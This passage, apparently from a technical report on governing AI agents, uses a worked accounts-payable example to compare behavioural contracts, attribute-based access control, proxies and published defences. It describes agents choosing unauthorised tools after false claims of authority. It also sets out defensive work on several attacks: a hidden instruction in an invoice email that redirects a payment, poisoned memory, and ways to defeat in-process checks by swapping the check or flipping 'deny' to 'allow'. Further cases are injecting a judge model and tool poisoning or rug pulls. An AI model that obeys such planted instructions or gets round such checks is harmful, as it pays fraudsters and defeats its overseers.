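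Because model output varies, compliance is probabilistic. An agent satisfies a contract at level (*p*, *δ*, *k*) if it complies with probability at least *p*, deviates by no more than *δ* and recovers within *k* steps. Bhardwaj also models drift, the gradual departure from specified behaviour. If drift grows at rate *α* and recovery corrects it at a faster rate *γ*, expected drift stays below *α*/*γ*.

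In 1,980 sessions with seven models, agents with contracts detected 5.2 to 6.8 minor violations per session, while agents without them detected none. The comparison is weak because an agent with no contract has nothing to check its conduct against. The results for hard rules are more useful to a buyer. Compliance ranged from 88% to 100%, and 88% would be far too low for a rule on who receives money.

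A company can attach a contract to an agent's identity by putting the contract's hash in the identity record. *Neuro-Symbolic Participation Governance for Verifiable AI Agents in Open Digital Twin Ecosystems* (2026) publishes code for a registry whose records hold a capability hash, a policy hash, an issuer and an expiry date. Its verification function checks the issuer, expiry and status, but another component has to compare the hashes with the running agent. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) has the owner sign each version of the rules and produces signed receipts that give an auditor evidence that the checks took place.

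Outsiders also need to know what a contract's numbers mean, because an identity record that listed only the three numbers would be ambiguous. Bhardwaj's three-part measure uses *k* as a limit on recovery steps. *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for testing agents after a change, cites that measure but treats *k* as a number of consecutive observations.

### A changed agent and a misled one

Suppose the company moves the accounts agent to a newer model that refers more doubtful invoices to the clerk. The model named in the certificate no longer matches, replay against the old model fails, and the refusal rate may leave its usual range. These signs correctly indicate that the agent has changed, but they don't show whether the change was legitimate, which depends on who authorised it. *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents keep to a declared identity, lets authorised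 updates, but not untrusted requests, create a new version of the identity contract. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says companies that deploy agents should renew the attestation behind a credential when the agent or its model changes.

The agent can keep its name when its model is replaced. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) bases an agent's continuity on its identity, memory and executable code, and treats the model as replaceable if the right person authorises the successor. The company would test the new model on old invoices, issue a new certificate under the same name and start a new behavioural baseline.

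The new model should be able to pass the test without repeating the old one's steps. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) defines a contract by a class of acceptable outcomes, which can include referring a case to a human, so the more cautious model could pass. If it handled 59 randomly chosen invoices without a failure, the company could be 95% confident that it would handle at least 95% of similar invoices acceptably. If the provider had replaced the model without telling anyone, the same alarms would be a reason to suspend the agent until someone had run those tests.

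When the hidden instruction in the invoice misleads the agent into changing supplier 117's bank details, the agent still has the approved model, prompt and tools, so its fingerprint matches. Replay will probably pass too, because the recorded input includes the malicious email and the genuine model follows the instruction again. One extra edit hardly changes a monthly average. In Zhou's own evaluation, the design could only trace attacks that injected content through a tool's output, using the signed log to find where the text had entered. A contract that forbids changes to bank details without confirmation could stop the edit whether or not the agent had changed, provided that something outside the model enforces it.

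Memory makes the two cases harder to separate. If the email also persuades the agent to remember that supplier 117 "now uses" the new account, the agent may keep paying the attacker after the clerk has deleted the email. This is a lasting change in conduct, but Zhou's hash still matches because it does not cover memory. A new certificate would not remove the false entry, so the company would have to find and delete it, starting from the logged message that introduced it.

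## Attribute-based access control over tool calls

Attribute-based access control (ABAC) applies written rules to facts about each tool call. An invoice agent can hold a valid key, run the approved model and still request a payment to a fraudster. ABAC could refuse that payment based on the amount, the payee and the age of the payee's bank details, without determining whether anyone has misled the agent.

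### The decision function

Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues (2014), in *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations*, set out NIST's definition. A subject, which can be a person or a program, asks to perform an operation on an object. The system grants or denies the request by testing attributes of the subject and object, and conditions in the environment, against a policy. An attribute is a name with a value, such as "department = accounts payable". Environment conditions, such as the time of day, belong to neither the subject nor the object. As a function,

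decision = *f*(*S*, *a*, *R*, *E*),

where *S* is the caller's attributes, *a* the action, *R* the attributes of the resource and *E* the environment conditions. The policy determines *f*.

Hu and colleagues treat an operation such as "read" or "edit" as a value from a fixed list, with no attributes of its own. This suits tool calls less well, because a payment call carries an amount and a supplier number that matter more than the tool's name. Cedar, a policy language from Amazon Web Services (AWS), adds a "context" to each request for such facts. According to *Understanding Cedar policies*, rules in Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's platform for running agents, can test a tool's arguments through this context and can also refer to the caller's OAuth token.

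When the invoice agent requests a payment, the policy enforcement point holds the call and passes its details to the policy decision point. A policy information point fetches the remaining attributes, for instance from the supplier database. The decision point evaluates the rules, and the enforcement point forwards or refuses the call.

Several rules may match one call and disagree, so the system needs a way to combine them. Cedar denies the call if any "forbid" rule matches. Otherwise it allows the call if any "permit" rule matches, and denies it if none does. Permit rules that a company's staff add later therefore can't override a forbid rule.

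Cedar returns only "allow" or "deny". A company that also wants to refer some calls to a person could extend the combining rule like this:

1. Deny the call if any forbid rule matches or no permit rule matches.
2. Otherwise, ask a human if any review rule matches.
3. Otherwise, allow the call.

### A policy for the invoice agent

The accounts office could govern its payment tool with five rules:

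1. Permit a payment if the caller's role is "invoice agent" and its user works in accounts payable.
2. Forbid it if the payment tool's status is anything but "approved".
3. Forbid it if the company has not verified the payee.
4. Forbid it if the payee's bank details changed less than 14 days ago.
5. Ask the clerk if the amount is above €10,000.

One morning the agent requests three payments. The clerk works in accounts payable, the tool is approved and all three payees are verified. But the agent changed the furniture supplier's bank details that morning because it followed the hidden instruction in the invoice email.

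| Rule | €640 to a stationer, details unchanged for 400 days | €8,400 to the furniture supplier, details changed today | €12,000 to a cleaning firm, details unchanged for 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Permit: role and department | Matches | Matches | Matches |
| 2. Forbid: tool not approved | No match | No match | No match |
| 3. Forbid: payee not verified | No match | No match | No match |
| 4. Forbid: recent bank change | No match | Matches | No match |
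| 5. Ask: above €10,000 | No match | No match | Matches |
| Decision | Allow | Deny | Ask the clerk |

Rule 3 lets the furniture payment through because the company verified the supplier years ago and the "verified" mark does not lapse when the account number changes. Rule 4 covers that gap, but it also delays payment to any supplier that really has changed banks, unless the clerk phones the supplier and pays by hand.

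The policy could still fail if the supplier database were unavailable. Cedar skips any rule that produces an error, such as one caused by a missing attribute, so without the date of the last bank change it would skip rule 4 and allow the furniture payment. The company can avoid this by moving the test into rule 1, so that the rule permits a payment only if the bank details are at least 14 days old. If the date were missing, Cedar would then skip rule 1 and deny the payment because no other rule permits it. Cedar also reports errors alongside its decision, so the enforcement point could refuse any call that produced one.

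### The same payment under roles and capability tokens

Under role-based access control, the payment server would look up the caller's role, find that invoice agents may schedule payments, and allow the €8,400 payment, just as it would allow one for €84,000. To reproduce the policy with roles alone, the company would need a separate role for each combination of department, amount band, payee status and age of bank details. If each of these had only two values, there would be 16 roles, and someone would have to move the agent between them as supplier records changed. Hu and colleagues call this growth in roles "role explosion". They treat role-based control as a special case of ABAC that uses role as its only attribute.

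A capability token is an unforgeable reference that carries the permission. The agent might hold a token for one payment of €8,400 to supplier 117. The server checks that the token is genuine and matches the call, and does not need to look up the agent's role. This protects well against a confused deputy, because nobody can trick an agent into using authority it does not hold. A narrow token does not stop a payment to a changed account number, but an ABAC decision point can check the supplier's record at the time of the call.

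*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, recommends combining roles to set broad entitlements, attributes to decide individual calls, and capabilities to pass narrower authority to sub-agents. In the accounts office, the payment agent would keep its narrow token, and the five rules would apply whenever it used the token.

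### Where to enforce the decision

A correct decision has no effect if the call can go around the enforcement point. The enforcement point can sit in at least four places, each open to different attackers:

| Enforcement point | Who can bypass it |
|---|---|
| Inside the agent's process | Anyone who can run code in that process |
| A proxy before the tool server, on the agent's machine | Anyone who can reconfigure the proxy, or who has another route to the server and valid credentials |
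| A gateway on another host | Anyone with another route and valid credentials, or who takes over the gateway |
| The operating system kernel | Anyone who exploits a kernel flaw or an unchecked system call, or who uses a stolen credential from another machine |

*Governed MCP* (Son, 2026) shows that a safety library running in the agent's process is easy to defeat. The attacker's code can leave out the library, replace its checking function with one that approves everything, or change a stored verdict from "deny" to "allow" before the program reads it. These methods need no bug in the library, because the agent's code has the same privileges as the check. But the attacker must be able to run code, and someone sending a malicious email has fewer ways to do that through an accounts agent with only mail, supplier and payment tools than through a coding agent with a shell.

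A proxy or remote gateway puts the check outside the agent's process, but the payment server must then refuse calls that don't come through it. Kodathala's test agents bypassed his gateway by using their built-in tools.

Son's design puts the check in the kernel, the part of the operating system that controls access to hardware and files. Agents run in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only route to a tool is through the kernel's gateway. If the gateway's safety model is unavailable, the gateway denies every tool call. Son counted 59 paths to the system and found that six of the 21 system calls open to ordinary programs still reached resources without a check. Only programs outside the sandbox can make those calls directly. Son had claimed in an earlier version of the paper that all 123 paths were covered, which suggests how hard it is to establish that a check is always invoked.

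The kernel gateway combines fixed rules with a language model that classifies each call as safe or dangerous. The fixed rules took about 11 microseconds per call and the model about 358 milliseconds. On 101 test prompts, 37 of them dangerous, removing the model cut the F1 score from 0.789 to 0.357. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a detector misses dangerous calls or flags harmless ones. This drop is evidence that simple checks on text and tool permissions miss many dangerous requests. It is weaker evidence about a policy like the accounts office's, which uses business facts that Son's rules did not have.

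Surapani and colleagues write that an enforcement point near the resource is harder to bypass than one near the model, but may have less information about the task, perhaps only a credential and a request. They recommend using several enforcement points. For example, the payment server could apply the five rules while a check near the agent compares each call with the clerk's request.

### Prompt instructions compared with a proxy

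An easier alternative is to tell the model which tools it may use. *Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) tested this with a registry of 507 tools, each labelled with a domain such as payments or analytics. Uppala wrote 200 tasks designed to make an agent use a tool outside its domain, split evenly among direct requests, indirect requests, false claims of authority, and two-step deceptions that began with a harmless request.

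Each of three models attempted every task under three conditions. In one, the model saw authorised and unauthorised tools with no guidance. In another, it saw the same tools and a prompt that listed the authorised ones and forbade the rest. In the third, a proxy removed unauthorised tools from the list before the model saw it. The proxy's design also includes a second check when the agent calls a tool, in case the model names one that was not on its list. The table gives the share of tasks in which the model chose an unauthorised tool:

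| Model | No guidance | Allowed list in the prompt | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

False claims of authority worked best against Claude Haiku 4.5. Without guidance, the model chose an unauthorised tool in 96% of those tasks, including one in which a supposed finance chief told an analytics agent to issue a $5,000 refund. The prompt reduced this to 22%.

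The proxy's zero follows from its design, since a model can't choose a tool missing from its list. The prompt results are more informative, but they probably overstate the risk for some models, because Uppala's main test forced the model to call a tool every time. In a follow-up, models could decline, and 100 of the requests had no suitable authorised tool. When restricted only by the prompt, Haiku made no tool call in 99% of these cases, compared with 35% for Qwen and 13% for Llama. These rates are not directly comparable with those in the table because the requests were different. But they suggest that a prompt works much better for some models than for others, which is a good reason not to rely on a prompt for payments.

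The follow-up also included 140 legitimate requests. Compared with the prompt, the proxy raised Llama's success rate from 77.9% to 82.1% and lowered Qwen's from 60.7% to 48.6%, while Haiku's stayed near 19%. The proxy denied no authorised calls, and Uppala attributes the differences to the change in which tools the models could see. The proxy's median processing time was 1.5 milliseconds on a single machine.

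Uppala's rules match an agent's role to a tool's domain and do not test amounts or payees. Such a proxy could block an analytics agent from using the payment tool. The invoice agent needs that tool, however, so the company would still need rules on the tool's arguments.

### AgentGuard's client and server

*AgentGuard* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) applies ABAC with a small client in the agent software and a central server. The client, which a developer adds with about ten lines of code, intercepts each tool call, sends the details to the server and enforces the server's decision. The server can apply fixed rules, use a language model or refer the call to a person. Rules can depend on the agent's identity, the tool, the arguments, the destination address and earlier calls in the session. Administrators can write rules in a policy language or using forms on a web page, where they can also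 see which rule decided each call.

This arrangement lets a company manage many agents from one place and keeps the rules out of the agent's reach. However, the client that enforces the decision is part of the agent software. An attacker who can run code there could use Son's methods to remove the client or change the server's answer from "deny" to "allow". The accounts office could reduce this risk by having the payment server get a decision directly from the AgentGuard server before paying.

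The paper reports no tests of AgentGuard against attacks. It compares AgentGuard's features with those of ten other systems but gives no attack success rate, false alarm rate or processing time. A company can use the paper as a description of a design, but not to estimate how many attacks the design would stop.

### Narrowing permissions automatically

A fixed policy has to cover every task an agent might perform, so it is usually too broad for any one of them. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write a policy for each task and propose changes as the agent learns more. The rules allow or forbid calls based on the tool and its arguments. Forbid rules take precedence, and Progent blocks any call that matches no rule.

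The model writes the initial policy from the user's request alone, before it has read anything an outsider could have written. When the clerk types "process the new invoices", the policy might let the agent read the mailbox, look up suppliers and schedule payments of up to €10,000. After the agent reads the furniture invoice, the model might propose to narrow the payment permission to €8,400 for supplier 117. Progent then checks whether

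*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*),

where *A*(*P*) is the set of all calls that the current policy permits and *A*(*P*′) is the set that the proposed one would permit. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether logical conditions can hold together, does this check. Every call in the narrower policy was already permitted, so the change takes effect automatically.

If the hidden instruction leads the model to propose permission to edit supplier records, the solver finds a call that the current policy does not permit, and Progent requires approval. Progent also requires approval for an update that removes ten permissions and adds one. Approval can come from a person or from a setting that accepts or refuses all such requests. The agent's permissions cannot grow without approval, even if an attacker controls what the model proposes.

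Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on the AgentDojo benchmark and from 70.3% to 3.9% on ASB, another benchmark of attacks on agents. Shi and colleagues ran these tests with GPT-4o and automatically accepted every request for wider permissions, to simulate a careless user. The low rates therefore reflect how well the model wrote and updated the policies, and exclude any protection a user would add by refusing requests. On AgentDojo, the initial policy alone reduced the rate to 2.5%.

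*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct policies, and that malicious tool results may lead the update mechanism to relax them. The solver prevents this from happening silently, but a busy clerk might still approve the change, although she would see few requests because only 6% of updates on AgentDojo needed approval. Surapani and colleagues advise showing the approver the exact action, its arguments and the sources that influenced it. The clerk would have a better chance of noticing the fraud if asked "Change supplier 117's account number to one from this morning's email?" than if asked "Allow supplier edit?"

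### Correct attributes and the wrong purpose

Suppose the furniture supplier's bank details have not changed for six years, and someone at the supplier emails an €8,400 invoice for chairs that nobody ordered. The email contains no hidden instruction. The five rules allow the payment because the agent has the right role, the clerk works in the right department, the tool is approved, the payee is verified and the amount is below the limit.

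Every attribute in the decision is correct, and the enforcement point has applied the policy as written, but the policy has no attribute for whether the company owes the money. Surapani and colleagues find the same gap in the major cloud providers' agent controls, which can check whether an agent may use a payment system but not whether a particular payment serves the task a person delegated.

The company can close part of the gap by judging purpose from facts that another system can check. A sixth rule could forbid payment unless the invoice matches a purchase order and a delivery record. This would stop the invoice for the chairs, but not one backed by a false order from a dishonest employee. Electricity bills usually have no purchase order, so the company would have to exempt them or send them to the clerk.

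The purchase order has to come from the purchasing system. If the policy relied on a "purpose" field that the agent filled in, the agent would probably copy "office chairs" from the false invoice. Surapani and colleagues warn that without a reliable source for such attributes, ABAC either refuses too many legitimate calls or depends on information from the model it is supposed to control.

Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs. Their example is an attacker who tricks an agent into preferring one product among several valid options. Narrower permissions cannot stop this, because the agent needs permission to choose any of the options.

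### Harmful sequences of permitted calls

An attacker can also split a forbidden action into permitted ones. The cleaning firm's €12,000 invoice goes to the clerk, but two €6,000 invoices do not. A rule could send a payment to the clerk when the total to one supplier over seven days exceeds €10,000. The decision point would need a running total that the agent can't edit, and would have to update it as it makes each decision. Otherwise, if two agents each asked to pay €6,000 at the same moment, the decision point could check both requests against a total of zero and permit both.

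An attacker can get around rule 4 by waiting. If the hidden instruction changes the furniture supplier's account number on 1 March and the attacker sends the invoice on 16 March, the new details are old enough to pass. A longer waiting period would also delay honest suppliers. It would be better to require the clerk's approval for every edit to bank details and keep rule 4 as a second check. The payment rules depend on the supplier record, so an agent that can edit the record freely can change the facts used to approve or block a payment.

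Another risky sequence is reading data and then sending it. An agent may be allowed to read the supplier list and to email suppliers, but emailing the whole list to one supplier would leak data. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) addresses such cases with SEAgent, which applies rules to the flow of information between tools. SEAgent labels each tool with five attributes: the object it handles, its action, its sensitivity, its privacy and its integrity. A language model proposes the labels and a person checks them. A rule could then stop the agent from sending data to outsiders after it has read something private.

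The same approach could keep text from outside emails out of the bank details field. It is harder to apply to payments, because the amount on a genuine invoice also comes from an outsider's email. A rule against every flow from email to payment would stop the agent from doing its job, and an exception for invoices would let the false invoice for the chairs through.

AgentGuard's rules can refer to earlier calls in a session, but an attacker can spread the calls over several days or agents. Surapani and colleagues name two main unresolved gaps in agent authorisation: limiting the combined effect of permitted calls, and enforcement at the time of the call.

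## Where policies and attributes come from

An ABAC decision depends on having the right rules and accurate attribute values. Rule 4 in the accounts office's policy stops the €8,400 payment because someone anticipated this kind of fraud and because the supplier database records when each account number last changed. Without the rule, or with a wrong date, the payment server would apply its policy correctly and still pay the attacker.

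Good rules are hard to write because nobody can list all of an agent's possible inputs in advance. *AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that recommends trips, whose policy would have to name every destination and landmark a user might ask about. A company can instead write a general pattern, such as "any address at our own domain", but the pattern will admit attacks if it is too loose and block legitimate work if it is too tight.

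### Who could falsify an attribute

Attributes come from four kinds of source:

| Source | Example in the accounts office | Who could falsify it |
|---|---|---|
| Verified record | The supplier's confirmed bank account | Anyone who can edit the record, including a misled agent |
| Platform event | The gateway's log of earlier calls | Anyone who controls the gateway or its log |
| Agent's own claim | "This account number came from the clerk" | Anyone whose text the agent reads |
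| Model inference | A second model's view that a payment fits the request | Anyone whose text that model reads |

Platform events are probably the hardest to falsify, though an attacker can make true events look harmless, for instance by waiting 15 days after changing a bank account. A model's inference can also be wrong even when there is no attacker.

An agent's claims are useful only if something else can check them. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira et al., 2026) describes a defence that has the agent report where it got each argument of a tool call, though the paper calls these reports "not fully trusted". If the agent attributes an account number to the user, the software searches the emails and other outside text that the agent has read, and an exact match counts against the claim. The search could miss a number that the agent has reformatted.

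*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for tracing what agents do, suggests that tools for sending email or updating databases may need arguments derived from the user's intent, verified tool results or explicit approval. Reliable information does not by itself give an agent permission to act. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes an agent that is allowed to send a report to a partner company's contact. A trusted directory can establish that the contact is Alice, but a document containing an instruction to copy in Bob cannot authorise that, however relevant the document is to the task. Similarly, an invoice can show the accounts agent how much a supplier is charging, but it can't authorise a new bank account.

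### Writing rules by hand

An expert can write a rule against a fraud the company has never experienced, and an auditor can read the rule. But a fixed rule can't cover every legitimate use. Sequeira and colleagues tested Progent, which restricts tools and their arguments, with one policy per agent. On their own benchmark, it blocked 97.7% of attacks but let only 69.2% of legitimate runs through. One email address was a proper recipient in some tasks and the attacker's chosen recipient in others, so a fixed list of permitted addresses had to either block the legitimate emails or allow the malicious ones. These results probably understate how well Progent would do with its per-task policies.

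A correct rule can also lose some of its restrictions before it reaches the tool. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, the policy permits sending one summary to Alice, but the system issues a credential that permits sending mail in general. The mail server correctly validates the credential, so it would also deliver the summary to Bob.

### Mining rules from past decisions

Policy mining derives access rules from decisions a company has already made. *Towards Harnessing the Power of LLMs for ABAC Policy Mining* (More and Sural, 2025) defines the task as finding the smallest set of rules that permits exactly the accesses on record, given the attributes of the users and resources. No known method solves this quickly for every large system, so practical methods find approximate solutions. *VEPA* (2026), which describes a policy that evolves while an agent works, cites research on mining from sparse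 logs, where a central concern is producing overly permissive rules.

More and Sural tested whether language models could mine access rules. They generated artificial systems from known rules, gave each model the resulting list of permitted and refused accesses, and checked how well the model's rules reproduced that list. With 15 users and 15 resources, Gemini 2.5 Pro was nearly perfect. They then tried systems with 500 to 5,000 user–resource pairs, about 10% of them permitted, and asked the model to reason step by step. Precision, the share of accesses allowed by the mined rules that should have been allowed, was 100% at 1,000 pairs, 54% at 2,000, 23% at 4,000 and 85% at 5,000.

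An office with 50 users and 80 resources has 4,000 user-resource pairs. At that size, the mined rules should have refused more than three-quarters of the accesses they allowed. Overall accuracy was 67%, while a policy that refused everything would have scored about 90%. Newer models may cope with larger systems, but the erratic results are a good reason to check mined rules against known decisions before using them.

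### Learning from an agent's normal work

AgentGuardian learns a policy for each tool from a staging period, in which people use the agent for ordinary tasks:

1. A monitor records the prompts, the model's reasoning, and the sequence of tool calls with their inputs and outputs.
2. The policy generator converts each call into 150 numbers representing its text, timing and length, and groups similar calls.
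3. For each group, it sets limits on numeric attributes such as the time of day and length of input. It also turns the text inputs into patterns, which a language model then merges.
4. It builds a control-flow graph, in which an arrow from one tool to another means that the second directly followed the first in at least one recorded run.

Once the agent is in service, AgentGuardian allows a call if

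(the path to the tool is in the graph) ∧ (*R*₁ ∨ *R*₂ ∨ … ∨ *R*ₖ),

where each *R* is the rule for one group of calls. In words, the agent must have reached the tool by a recorded path, and the call must fit at least one group.

The paper includes a policy for a research agent's file-reading tool. It allows reading between 07:33 and 20:25 and is meant to limit the agent to text files in two folders. But the printed pattern has a third alternative that matches any path without spaces, so the policy would also allow the agent to read a text file in a folder of passwords. The policy is readable, so a human reviewer could catch this, but the company would have to assign one.

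Abaev and colleagues tested the method on a research assistant, which summarises files and emails the result, and on an IT support agent. They learned each policy from 60 legitimate runs, then tested it on 40 more legitimate runs and 10 that broke the policy:

| Result | Research assistant | IT support | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations detected | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Legitimate runs wrongly blocked | 5 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 8 of 80 (10%) |
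| Legitimate runs that failed through model error | 4 of 40 | 2 of 40 | 6 of 80 (7.5%) |

In the last row, the agent's model had invented a file name or proposed an irrelevant tool, and AgentGuardian flagged the result. This is useful because an accounts office would also want to stop a payment to an invented supplier. Still, 14 of the 80 legitimate runs were blocked or failed. With a smaller model running the agents, model errors rose from 6 to 37.

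With only 20 violations, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 97%. The published examples are also fairly crude. One has an email address with two @ signs, and another adds an obviously suspicious system command to a complaint about a slow computer. A fraudster who knew the usual range of invoices would keep fake invoices within it.

### A month of invoices

Suppose the accounts office observes its agent for a month and logs the country of each payee's bank from the supplier record. Every supplier it pays that month banks in Germany. A policy learned in AgentGuardian's way might then allow a payment if:

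- the agent has just read an email and looked up a supplier;
- the supplier number has three digits;
- the amount is between €12 and €9,940;
- the time is between 08:02 and 17:46;
- the payee's bank is in Germany.

The next month, a Portuguese tile maker that has been on file for six years sends its half-yearly invoice for €3,200. The payment meets every condition except the one on country, so the policy blocks it. The clerk can pay by hand and have Portugal added to the rule, but the policy will then block the first Polish invoice. Removing the country condition would prevent this, but it would also permit payments to accounts in any country.

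The policy might let the furniture fraud through. If the attacker uses a German account, the €8,400 payment meets every condition on the list, so only the control-flow graph could stop the fraud, by blocking the earlier edit to the supplier's record. If no supplier changed banks during the month, the graph has no arrow to the editing tool, and AgentGuardian blocks the edit, along with every genuine change of bank. If one supplier did change banks, the arrow exists, but the pattern for new account numbers rests on a single example, and patterns learned from few examples can be very loose. When Abaev and colleagues used only 10 runs, their pattern for a file-writing tool accepted any text. It became much stricter with 60 runs.

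The office's own rule 4 would stop the payment because its author knew how invoice fraud works, which can't be learned from a month of honest invoices.

### Attacks and rare payments in the traces

AgentGuardian assumes that nothing misleading happens during staging. If a fraudulent email arrives then and nobody notices, the learned policy will treat the agent's response as normal. Abaev and colleagues say that a company can exclude inputs below a minimum frequency or have its IT staff review unusual ones.

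A frequency threshold would probably remove a single fraudulent edit, but it would also remove the Portuguese invoice if that had arrived during the month, because each happened only once. An attacker who sent ten such emails might get past it. The tests don't show how much contamination the method can tolerate, because Abaev and colleagues generated the legitimate runs themselves. The office could reduce the risk by learning from invoices that are six months old, since unpaid suppliers would have complained by then. That would remove only the frauds someone had noticed.

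Agent-Sentry provides better evidence on unfamiliar but legitimate work. It learns from legitimate runs and successful attacks, then combines a classifier, a list of known argument values and a language model that judges the remaining cases. On tasks similar to those it had learned from, it allowed 96.4% of legitimate runs and blocked 96.8% of attacks. Sequeira and colleagues then tested it, without retraining, on the original tasks of AgentDojo and of AgentDyn, which extends AgentDojo with open-ended tasks. It still blocked 90.9% of attacks but allowed only 64.4% of legitimate runs.

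They attribute the fall partly to new sequences of tools and partly to requests such as "pay the bill", which leave the agent to find the account number and amount in outside text. The clerk's "process the new invoices" is the same kind of request. Sequeira and colleagues reply that a company can keep adding new runs to the training data and pass uncertain cases to the judge model. This should help with new kinds of work that soon become common, but it will help less with an invoice that arrives twice a year.

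### Letting a model infer the attributes

A language model can assess a payment that has no precedent. Ma, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *MetaPermit*, use a model to describe each tool call and leave the decision to fixed rules. The model receives the user's request, the tool's description, the arguments and the results of earlier calls. It then chooses a value for each of five meta-attributes, which describe how the call relates to the request:

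| Question | Possible values | Intended evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Does the user want an action? | True, false | Request only |
| Is the request clear? | Clear, ambiguous, incomprehensible | Request only |
| Is the action risky? | High, low | Request and proposed call |
| Does the tool serve the user's goal? | Direct, prerequisite, supporting, misaligned | Request and proposed call |
| Do the arguments fit the request? | Aligned, misaligned | Request and proposed call |

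MetaPermit checks nine rules in order and applies the first that matches. The last rule denies anything the others don't match, including malformed answers from the model. In the paper's example, Alice asks her agent to refund Bob $1,500, but a note planted in her transaction history contains an instruction to send the money to Eve. The model marks the payment tool as "direct" but the recipient as "misaligned", so MetaPermit denies the call under a rule against misaligned arguments. The agent receives the reason and tries again with Bob's account.

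An auditor can see the five values and the rule that applied, and so find out which judgement was wrong. The auditor has much less to examine when a model outputs only "allow" or "deny".

Ma and colleagues ran 7,545 attack cases on each of three models, using AgentDojo and AgentDyn:

| Model | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, MetaPermit | User tasks completed, undefended | User tasks completed, MetaPermit |
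|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 26.49% | 0.00% | 62.4% | 50.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 2.85% | 0.08% | 62.8% | 53.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.01% | 1.50% | 45.6% | 31.9% |

The 0.08% is six cases in which MiniMax-M2.7 only mentioned the attacker's text while reasoning, and no harmful call ran. The security results are strong for the two larger models, but MetaPermit considerably reduced how much open-ended work was completed. On AgentDyn's GitHub tasks, Qwen3-235B completed 69% without a defence and 19% with MetaPermit.

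The decisions also vary between runs. Ma and colleagues submitted 50 calls 20 times each with identical inputs. MetaPermit gave the same verdict every time for 42% of the calls, compared with 32% for a model that decided directly. The other 58% received at least one different verdict, so an office could see an invoice refused that was allowed the day before.

### Injecting the model that judges

The inferring model reads tool results, so it may read the attacker's email too. Ma and colleagues tested this with 95 malicious calls, adding injected text that disclosed the rules and specified which values to choose. The injection changed the risk rating to a permissive value in 16.8% of cases. MetaPermit denied all 95 calls anyway, because the model still marked their arguments as misaligned. If these calls are representative, the true bypass rate is below about 3% with 95% confidence. The test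 used only one model, and other injected wording might work better.

Its detailed results also appear to conflict with the paper's claim that retrieved content has no influence on the first two meta-attributes. These changed to permissive values in 2.1% and 1.1% of cases. Random variation could explain the changes, but so could the design, since the published prompt includes the tool results when it asks one model for all five values. A company could rule out the second explanation by inferring those two values in a separate call that contains only the user's request.

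Ma and colleagues describe their guarantee as "architectural rather than semantic". The rules always treat the same values the same way, but can't establish that the values are true. They defend the design by arguing that an attacker has to obtain a whole combination of permissive values, and that a failure can be traced to a particular value.

This is less reassuring when the request is vague. The clerk's "process the new invoices" doesn't include a payee, amount or account. MetaPermit prompts the model to accept arguments that the user did not specify if they seem reasonable, and a payment of €8,400 to a furniture supplier probably would. Sequeira and colleagues concede a similar weakness in their judge model, which won't reliably block a fake invoice that looks real but carries the attacker's account number.

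For payments, it would be safer to let learned limits and model inferences restrict what the agent may do, but never grant permission. The office's hand-written rules would define which payments are possible. A payment outside the learned range would go to the clerk, so the Portuguese invoice would take a minute or two of her time instead of being refused.

A model can also help write the rules without deciding which take effect. In *ActGov* (2026), a model drafts rules from tool specifications, legitimate runs and observed attacks. The rules take effect only after a formal check confirms that they preserve set security conditions and an administrator reviews them. *VEPA* also replays earlier cases to check whether a change that fixes one failure would undo correct decisions. If the model proposed deleting rule 4 because the rule had delayed an honest supplier's payment, replaying the furniture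 invoice would show the €8,400 going to the attacker.

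## Governing tools from registration to retirement

Rule 2 in the accounts office's policy forbids a payment unless the payment tool's status is "approved". Someone has to grant that status based on evidence and withdraw it when the tool changes. Otherwise the policy may allow calls to a tool that no longer does what the company approved.

Tools need their own governance partly because the model uses their descriptions as guidance, and many hosts do not show users these descriptions by default (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025, *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)*). Whoever runs the server can also change a tool's description or code after the tool has been approved. If the payment tool runs on its publisher's machines, it can change between two payments without any file changing in the accounts office.

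There are too many tools to check informally. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 tools that developers created in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026.

### Poisoning, squatting and rug pulls

Tool poisoning means putting instructions for the model into a tool's description or other metadata. Errico and colleagues give the example of a description that tells the agent to check its permissions by reading a file of cloud credentials and sending it to a "diagnostic tool". A model could mistake this for a normal step in using the tool. The attack may work even if the agent never calls the poisoned tool, because the description is in the model's input from the start.

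Tool squatting means imitating a trusted tool's name, and often its description. When Errico and colleagues were writing, Slack had no official MCP server, but anyone could install packages called `slack-mcp-server` and `slack-mcp-server-v2`. The packages may be harmless, but a user can't tell from their names who published them. In *ETDI*, Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025) call such impersonation "tool poisoning", a term that most other work uses for hidden instructions.

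A rug pull is a harmful change to a tool after users have approved it. In September 2025, someone altered an unofficial server for Postmark, an email delivery service, so that it secretly copied every outgoing email to an attacker. The package had 1,500 downloads a week, and users who always ran the latest version received the change automatically. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to the protocol, lists less obvious forms, including a malicious update to a library that the tool depends on and a series of small changes that each look harmless.

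### What a public registry checks

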